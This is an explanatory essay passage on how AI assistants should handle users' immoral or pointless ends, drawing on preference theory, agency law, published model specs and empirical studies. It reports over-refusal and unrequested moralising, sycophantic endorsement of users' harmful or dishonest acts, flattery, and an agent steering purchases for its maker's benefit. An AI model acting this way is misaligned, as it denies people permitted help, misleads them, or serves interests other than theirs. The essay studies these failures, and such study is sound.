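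Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers use "aligned" for competing aims, which include doing tasks reliably and meeting some outside moral standard. Engineers often say that an assistant is or isn't aligned without specifying which aim they mean. An assistant that wrote the fraudster a flawless email would be aligned if only reliability mattered, but badly misaligned by almost any moral standard.

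### Machines that satisfy preferences

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made an influential proposal to build machines whose only objective would be to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences were and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty would give a machine a reason to ask the heir whether he really wants to spend everything on marble before ordering it.

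Russell meant everybody's preferences, so the pensioners' wish to keep their savings would count against the fraudulent email. But a sum of everybody's preferences also includes cruel ones. Russell represented a person's concern for someone else as a number. If *a* is how well off Alice is in herself, *b* is how well off Bob is, and *c* is how much she cares about Bob, then her overall satisfaction is:

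*U* = *a* + *c* × *b*

If Alice enjoys Bob's misery, *c*, the weight she gives his wellbeing, is negative. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences when he added up people's utilities. Russell cited him and cautiously suggested that AI designers might do the same, which amounts to treating a negative *c* as zero.

Envy and pride are harder to deal with. Suppose Alice also minds being worse off than Bob, with strength *e*, and enjoys being better off than him, with strength *p*. Then:

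*U* = *a* + *cb* − *e*(*b* − *a*) + *p*(*a* − *b*) = (1 + *e* + *p*)*a* + (*c* − *e* − *p*)*b*

If *c* is 0.1, *e* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.1, the number multiplying Bob's well-being is −0.2, even though Alice wishes him well. A machine that looked only at this number couldn't distinguish her from someone who hated him. If it ignored every such negative number, it would ignore much ordinary ambition, including the heir's wish for a taller monument than the one in the next village. Russell pointed out that envy and pride work like malice in the sum, but he had no equally simple remedy for them.

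### What a good assistant does

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that removing cruel preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because preferences are the wrong thing for an assistant to serve. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People form preferences from their values and from the reasons they see for things, so their preferences aren't basic.
2. Preferences change. When someone has simply learned more, an assistant can serve the better-informed preference.
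3. But people also drift, decide to live differently, or get used to bad circumstances, and then the new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones.
4. So an assistant sometimes needs a standard other than the person's preferences to decide which of them to serve.
5. For an AI that helps one person, the right standard is the one that suits its role, which for a general assistant is the ideal of a good assistant.

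The fifth step doesn't follow from the others, since the standard could instead be the person's welfare or morality as a whole. The case for the role is partly practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how engineers could implement "what one morally ought to do", whereas people have a fairly good idea of what helping someone well involves.

They add that developers already train assistants in roughly this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would score well. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would want it themselves. A rater who sees no point in counting grass can still tell whether the spreadsheet adds up the blades correctly.

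On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It makes sure someone facing a hard choice is well informed and then leaves the choice to her. It gives her values priority over a passing request, but lets those values change. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry man who wished somebody harm, and might refuse if he asked it to harm them directly.

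This gives sensible answers to the four requests. The assistant makes the grass-counter's spreadsheet. It tells the heir what £200,000 would pay for in his old age, then gives him his plan. It tries to talk the grudge-holder out of his letter, and it refuses to write the fraudulent email.

But it isn't clear that the role explains these answers. A henchman can be a good assistant of a kind, so the role alone doesn't rule out the email. People in different roles would also handle the letter differently. A librarian might lend the grudge-holder a book of insults without asking why he wanted it, while a solicitor would warn him about libel. The email is ruled out because the pensioners have a claim not to be robbed, which they would have whatever the helper's job was.

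Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that the role's norms should come from everyone with a stake in them, not just users. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. The copyright holders could reasonably object, so we might give them a veto. In the same way, people could veto the use of assistants to defraud them. But we wouldn't want the heir's disappointed cousins to have a veto over the monument, so someone still has to decide whose objections are reasonable. That decision requires a view about what people owe each other, and the ideal of a good assistant was supposed to let engineers avoid taking one.

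Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a stronger argument against making an assistant maximise the satisfaction of preferences. Suppose it earns a score for how well it carries out each request, and aims for the highest total. A perfect grass spreadsheet might earn 10 points and a mediocre monument plan 4. The assistant would then score higher by persuading the heir to count grass instead. The researchers suggest building assistants that compare outcomes only within a single request, so that the assistants gain nothing by changing what people ask for. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

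### The law of agents

The law already has rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare AI systems with human agents, such as a buyer who places orders for a client, whom the law calls the principal. An agent may do what the principal has asked for and whatever else she reasonably understands the task to require. If the heir's agent has to get a document to the stonemason overnight, she may choose the courier. She also owes the heir a duty of loyalty, which means acting only for his benefit in anything she does as his agent.

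An assistant's loyalty to its user rules out some filtering. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. An AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. An assistant that steered the heir towards one quarry because of such a deal would be putting its maker's ends before his, which is different from refusing to help him hurt somebody.

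Loyalty also has a limit, because a principal's authority never overrides the law. That rules out helping with the fraud, but it may not rule out helping with the letter, which could be cruel and still legal. Riedl and Desai also warn against treating software as if it were a human agent. A buyer who breaks the law for her client can go to prison, which gives her a reason to refuse that a program doesn't have, so developers have to train an assistant to refuse.

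### Ends that form along the way

The users discussed so far already know what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people often work out what they want while using a system, and that the system influences the result. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. The heir may want to stop worrying about the money today, plan to retire at sixty, think of himself as a devout man, and value security. If these conflict, it is unclear which an assistant should defer to.

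Kanwal and Tran draw on psychological research that makes deference look even harder. People rate a medical treatment more highly when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. After choosing something, they often come to value it more, especially if their original preference was weak. They also tend to persist with things they have already put effort into. So if the heir is only half decided and asks for "some ideas", a detailed drawing from the assistant may help make up his mind. And if the grudge-holder was merely angry on the day he asked, ten rounds of revision could turn that anger into a plan he sticks to.

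One proposal treats alignment as a problem of control, in which designers regulate an AI's influence on how people's preferences develop. The changes should be ones that people endorse on reflection, with good evidence and without manipulation. But somebody has to decide which changes to encourage. An assistant could gradually steer a man who counts blades of grass towards company, and he might be glad of it afterwards. He might have been equally glad if it had steered him towards golf, so his later approval is weak evidence that it was right to steer him.

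Kanwal and Tran would reply that no system is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier than others. That seems right, but it supports a fairly modest conclusion. An assistant can show the heir several ways to spend his money before it draws any of them, and it can ask the grudge-holder what he hopes the letter will achieve. Both men would then have more chance to form their own ends, without an assistant deciding what kind of person they should become.

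### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents about how their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists among its principles maximising users' autonomy, as far as is safe and feasible, and minimising harm. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution under which Claude should consider what users want at the moment, their deeper goals, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term well-being.

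OpenAI ranks instructions, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can't override the hard rules, most of which forbid the model to contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking itself. Much of the rest of the Spec consists of defaults, which users and developers can change. Anthropic also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but it leaves most decisions to Claude's judgment and explains the reasons it wants Claude to weigh.

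OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree about moralising. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write it, and breaks the rules if it begins by telling the user to consider the ethics of selling tobacco. Anthropic likewise counts lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice among the faults of an overcautious assistant. The grass-counter and the heir should therefore get what they ask for without a lecture. The tobacco example goes much further than tolerating pointless ends, since a successful tobacco company will shorten some of its customers' lives. A neighbour who helped with the plan might feel complicit. OpenAI's answer seems to be that the business is legal and the user hasn't asked whether it is right.

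Both companies also lean towards autonomy when users risk only their own welfare. Under OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, an assistant asked for advice about extreme fasting should explain the dangers and suggest safer alternatives, but still give useful information if the person decides to go ahead. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only them, and generally to favour autonomy. So either assistant could warn the heir that he will have nothing left to live on, and should then help him choose the marble.

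OpenAI makes exceptions, however. In October 2025 it added a root-level section, which users can't switch off, that discourages its models from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. If the grass-counter talked to nobody but ChatGPT, it should still give him his spreadsheet but avoid drawing him further away from people. In December 2025 OpenAI also added principles for users under 18, which rule out taking part in dangerous activities and encourage the model to involve parents or other trusted adults. Mill's principle didn't cover children either. But the rule about isolation also applies to competent adults, so OpenAI limits its models' deference even to adults making choices about their own lives.

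Neither company would want its assistant to write the fraudulent email for someone who had explained what it was for. The letter is a harder case. OpenAI says that if a user asks the model to roast him, it should generally do so despite a default against abuse. That user is waiving his own protection, much as Prude could give up his right not to read the novel. The grudge-holder can't waive his friend's protection, so the example doesn't show that ChatGPT should write the letter. But humiliating someone isn't physical harm and may not be illegal, so the hard rules OpenAI describes don't obviously forbid it either.

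A refusal is somewhat more likely under Anthropic's approach, because Claude is supposed to consider harm to third parties and to treat a clear intention to hurt someone as a reason to withhold help it would otherwise give. Claude could still give the grudge-holder part of what he wants by helping him write an honest letter about how his friend once treated him, to send to the friend rather than to the guests. In September 2025 OpenAI changed its guidance on refusals in a similar direction, so that a model should give as much help as it safely can. It would take experiments to find out how closely the assistants follow either document.

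### The same answer to everyone who asks

The grudge-holder said openly what he wanted. If he had asked only for a blunt letter about a former friend, the assistant might not have known about the grudge, though the neighbour with the empty seat in her car would have. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intentions, what he will do with its answer, or what other safeguards exist. OpenAI's 2024 *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of phishing emails. The fraudster wants them, but a security company may also want a supply for training detection software.

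Since the same words can come from very different people, an assistant in effect chooses a response to all of them. Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be best overall. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a realistic phishing email. For 990 of them it is worth 1 unit each in better security, while the other 10 will each use it to do 200 units of harm:

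990 × 1 − 10 × 200 = −1,010

Refusing is better, even though 99% of the requests are innocent. But suppose the fraudsters could easily get an email nearly as good elsewhere, so that the assistant's help adds only 20 units of harm for each of them. Then writing it is better:

990 × 1 − 10 × 20 = 790

The second case is realistic for some requests because, as Riedl and Desai point out, malicious users can also run models without safety training. For requests that could lead to mass deaths, even one dangerous user in a million could justify refusing everyone.

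This way of deciding avoids guessing what each person is like, but it can be hard on honest people. The assistant may refuse a security trainer even though there is nothing wrong with his end and he has told the truth. He would have some reason to resent that, and the company could reasonably let him prove who he is. The method also gives no reason to refuse the grass-counter. However many people ask for grass spreadsheets, none of them is likely to hurt anyone, and the opinion that counting grass is a waste of time doesn't make it more harmful.

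Refusing pointless requests would do more damage at this scale than a neighbour's refusal does. Suppose 10,000 people with odd but harmless ends each ask three human helpers, and each helper independently has a one in ten chance of refusing. All three refuse only about 10 of the 10,000:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

Now suppose they ask the same assistant three times, and it always refuses the oddest tenth of the requests. It turns away 1,000 people, and asking again doesn't help them. Real assistants are less consistent, and people can try a rival's product, but rival companies may train theirs to refuse the same things. Mistakenly granting a request spreads the same way. If an assistant helps with a new kind of fraud, it helps everyone who thinks of it, whereas a dishonest clerk can help only so many people in a day.

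Because an AI assistant has so many users, filtering their ends is also a form of power. OpenAI writes that if it trained models to obey only instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality "at a very broad level". It says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

This is a good reason for OpenAI not to judge whether monuments are worth building. It is a weaker reason to help with the letter, because OpenAI can't avoid taking a position on other people's claims. Writing every humiliating letter would also be a policy, one that favoured senders over the people they wrote about. Complete deference can also concentrate power in users. An official who wanted to persecute a minority once needed thousands of clerks and policemen, some of whom might have refused. Assistants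 that always obeyed could do much of the clerks' work. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

Publishing the rules limits a company's power somewhat. OpenAI says a public document lets people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or what the company intended, and compares the document to a written constitution that people have to interpret in hard cases. The comparison is generous, because citizens can usually vote for the people who amend their constitution, whereas OpenAI's staff approve changes to the Model Spec after hearing what the public thinks, and users who disagree can complain or leave.

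If the grudge-holder leaves an assistant that refuses him, how much that helps depends on what else he can use. If it won't sharpen his insults, he can still write them himself. But if he could send letters, order printing and make payments only through the same few assistants, their makers would be like the owner of the only shop for miles, and to refuse him they would need the kind of justification a government needs for a ban.

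## How do AI assistants treat immoral and ill-judged ends in practice?

AI assistants may not behave as their makers' published guidelines say they should. One might refuse to write the grudge-holder's letter, another might lecture him about forgiveness, and a third might write it and praise his courage. To find out what assistants actually do, researchers have classified large numbers of real conversations and put thousands of test questions to many models. They have mostly looked for two errors, sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them more than they deserve) and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests).

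### Supporting and resisting what users value

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined how Claude responds to the values people express. They began with 700,000 conversations from about a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended heavily on interpretation, not just facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and classify the responses.

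| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 conversations | Share of those with values to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

The percentages in the first column must be shares of the whole sample, since they add up to only 64.3%, although Huang and colleagues describe them as shares of the conversations in which users expressed values. The second column adjusts for this.

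Strong resistance means refusing a request or arguing for opposing values. It was especially common when users seemed to value "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", often because they wanted something like hacking techniques. Reframing means accepting a person's concern but suggesting another way to look at it. This was especially common in conversations about mental health and relationships.

The figures of about two-thirds support and 8% resistance describe how Claude responded to the values users stated, not to their ends. The most common of these values were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, which people can want for almost any end. A fraudster who asks for a clear email has expressed the value of clarity, and an assistant that writes it supports that value. The figures also don't show whether Claude resisted too often or too rarely, because nobody counted how many of these users wanted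 something immoral. Resisting 8% would be too much if 2% of them did, and too little if 20% did.

Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own answers, because its training emphasises helpfulness. They also found that when users expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value about 20% of the time if it supported them and 1.2% of the time if it strongly resisted. They leave open whether this mirroring is a suitable response to the user or a form of sycophancy.

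### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for sycophancy more directly by measuring how often 11 models from several companies endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

| What the models responded to | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
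| quarrels in which readers had blamed the person asking | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

In the first result, "48% more" could mean a relative increase, which would put the models' endorsement rate at about 58% of users' actions, or a difference in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The article's main text fits either reading, but its chart shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%, which suggests percentage points.

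The statements in the last row include several kinds of deceit. One person considers claiming to have sent some documents earlier and had them returned in the post, and another thinks of copying a former supervisor's signature on to some work and submitting it. The 47% is the share of approvals among answers that explicitly took a side. The typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, and 47% of those is about 670, or roughly a tenth of the whole set. Cheng and colleagues found the same general pattern when they classified the other answers in different ways, although helping someone without comment is different from telling him he is right.

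The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask readers whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, treated the top comment as the correct verdict and made each model answer with an abbreviation for either "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong". The average of 51% shows that models often tell people they have done nothing wrong when other readers think they have. It doesn't by itself show that models are biased towards whoever is asking, because a model that tossed a coin would have sided with half the users. The researchers ran the tests from March to August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the companies have since replaced.

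A better test for bias is to give a model both sides of the same quarrel. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of someone angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. If a model clears the child when the child asks, and the mother when she asks, it seems to be siding with whoever is talking to it. This method comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of sycophancy measures, and doesn't rely on Reddit users' verdicts about who was right. However, some quarrels are nobody's fault, and then clearing both people would be correct. The 2026 paper also finds that sycophancy differs between consumer apps and the API that programmers use, so researchers who test models through the API may get different answers from the ones ordinary users see.

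### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot treated their behaviour as justified rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

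The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so approval may have made people more stubborn, or condemnation may have made them more apologetic, or both. It also didn't establish who was at fault in these 800 quarrels. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case a chatbot that talked them out of apologising would have done them no harm. The other two experiments avoid the problem of unknown fault if Reddit's readers judged correctly. Participants imagined being someone those readers had blamed, and approval reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other.

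According to the preprint, the researchers aimed to measure how common sycophancy is, not to define how a model ought to behave. If the grudge-holder's friend did treat him badly, a good assistant might agree with him about that and still tell him not to read out the letter. A yes-or-no measure of approval can't record both parts of that answer.

### Messages people wish they hadn't sent

An assistant can also help someone do something he later regrets. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. This was again largely a developer's study of its own model, and Claude classified the conversations, though two of the four researchers worked outside Anthropic. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are false, his value judgments aren't really his own,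 or his actions don't fit his values.

They mostly measured the potential for this, because a single conversation rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a person's view of reality, for example by confirming delusions. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

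Some of these conversations resembled the grudge-holder's. Claude told people that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic", and it enthusiastically approved confrontational tactics against neighbours, relatives and business rivals. It also wrote messages that users sent to former partners or family members and regretted, sometimes immediately. The reactions the researchers quote include "it wasn't me". They found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and they treat this as a minimum, since people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

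The standard is the user's own values, so it doesn't protect the person who receives the message. If the grudge-holder sent a vicious letter and remained proud of it, he would not count as disempowered. Sharma and colleagues also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they thought an assistant shouldn't empower such people. The low rates therefore don't measure how often Claude helped people who openly wanted to hurt someone.

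The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. People choose whether to leave a rating, so these conversations may not be typical. Still, the ratings suggest that a user's approval is poor evidence that an assistant has served them well. This matters because developers use people's judgments of answers in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers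 were.

Anthropic has since trained newer models to flatter less. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on 37,657 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives, drawn from about 639,000 conversations in March and April 2026. In the main results, quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic set the criteria, which included whether Claude was willing to push back and whether it praised people's ideas in proportion to their merit.

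Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance from Claude Opus 4.7 as from its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It gave both models real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and graded what they wrote next. This is a demanding test of whether a model can stop flattering people, but it can't show whether Opus 4.7 also argues more with people who are right.

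### Refusing what is harmless

Tests for over-refusal usually contain requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Many of the older tests that use written requests have become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from such collections, and describes the classic collections as "close to saturated", meaning that they no longer distinguish well between models.

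Some models that accept audio still often refuse spoken requests that only seem harmful. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of such requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The models made too little use of background information that showed the requests to be innocent, and on average they refused less often when the researchers also gave them that information as text. The researchers chose requests likely to confuse the models, so these rates don't show how often the models refuse ordinary users' requests.

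Refusals also differ in how they treat the person asking. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to explain themselves. An explanation helps an honest security trainer who wants sample phishing emails, because he can then answer the objection, but it can also turn into a lecture. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals from 1 to 5, and the worst grade covers scolding the user and refusing safe requests related to the original one. The scale has no obvious place for an assistant that does everything the user asked but also lectures him, so a lecture about greed at the top of an otherwise excellent plan for the heir's monument would be easy to miss.

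Deciding which refusals are mistakes also requires a moral judgment. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help people get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A test that counted every broken rule as a harm would count these refusals as successes, so someone has to decide which rules deserve to be obeyed.

Tests like these also reveal little about how models treat pointless ends. They consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they wouldn't include a request for a spreadsheet to count blades of grass. A model could answer every question in such a test and still urge the person counting grass to do something else.

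### Why the two errors need to be measured together

Suppose 1,000 people describe a quarrel to an assistant, and half of them were at fault. These four assistants and their figures are invented.

| Assistant | People at fault it sides with | Blameless people it criticises |
|---|---|---|
| sides with everyone | 500 | 0 |
| tosses a coin | 250 | 250 |
| criticises everyone | 0 | 500 |
| judges fairly well | 100 | 50 |

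Cheng and colleagues' test with the 2,000 quarrels measures only the first kind of error, because readers had blamed every person in it. An assistant that criticised everyone would get a perfect score. If the test contained only blameless people, the perfect score would go to an assistant that always took the user's side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains models to flatter less, therefore also reports how often they are too critical. It warns that such training can make a model criticise people who did nothing wrong.

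A similar problem arises when users disagree with an assistant. Suppose it warns the heir that he will have nothing to live on once he has built the monument. It should drop the warning if he replies that he has a good pension, but not if he only repeats that he is sure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested models with both kinds of reply and found that methods for making them resist empty pressure often made them worse at accepting real evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar pattern across models. Those that gave in to users least also tended to be the least willing to change their answers in light of other information, with a correlation of 0.90 among models whose developers publish the underlying files.

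The trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes may partly result from how researchers run the tests. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the rates at which models gave in and corrected mistakes rose and fell together when models had to stop before they had finished reasoning. When models could finish, the two rates no longer moved together, and models corrected themselves more often than they gave in. The paper recommends that tests of sycophancy allow full replies and report both rates.

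Researchers also need to measure refusal of harmful requests separately. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that making models less sycophantic by altering their internal activity did not consistently make them better at refusing such requests. An assistant could therefore stop telling the grudge-holder that he is right about his friend and still write the letter he asks for.
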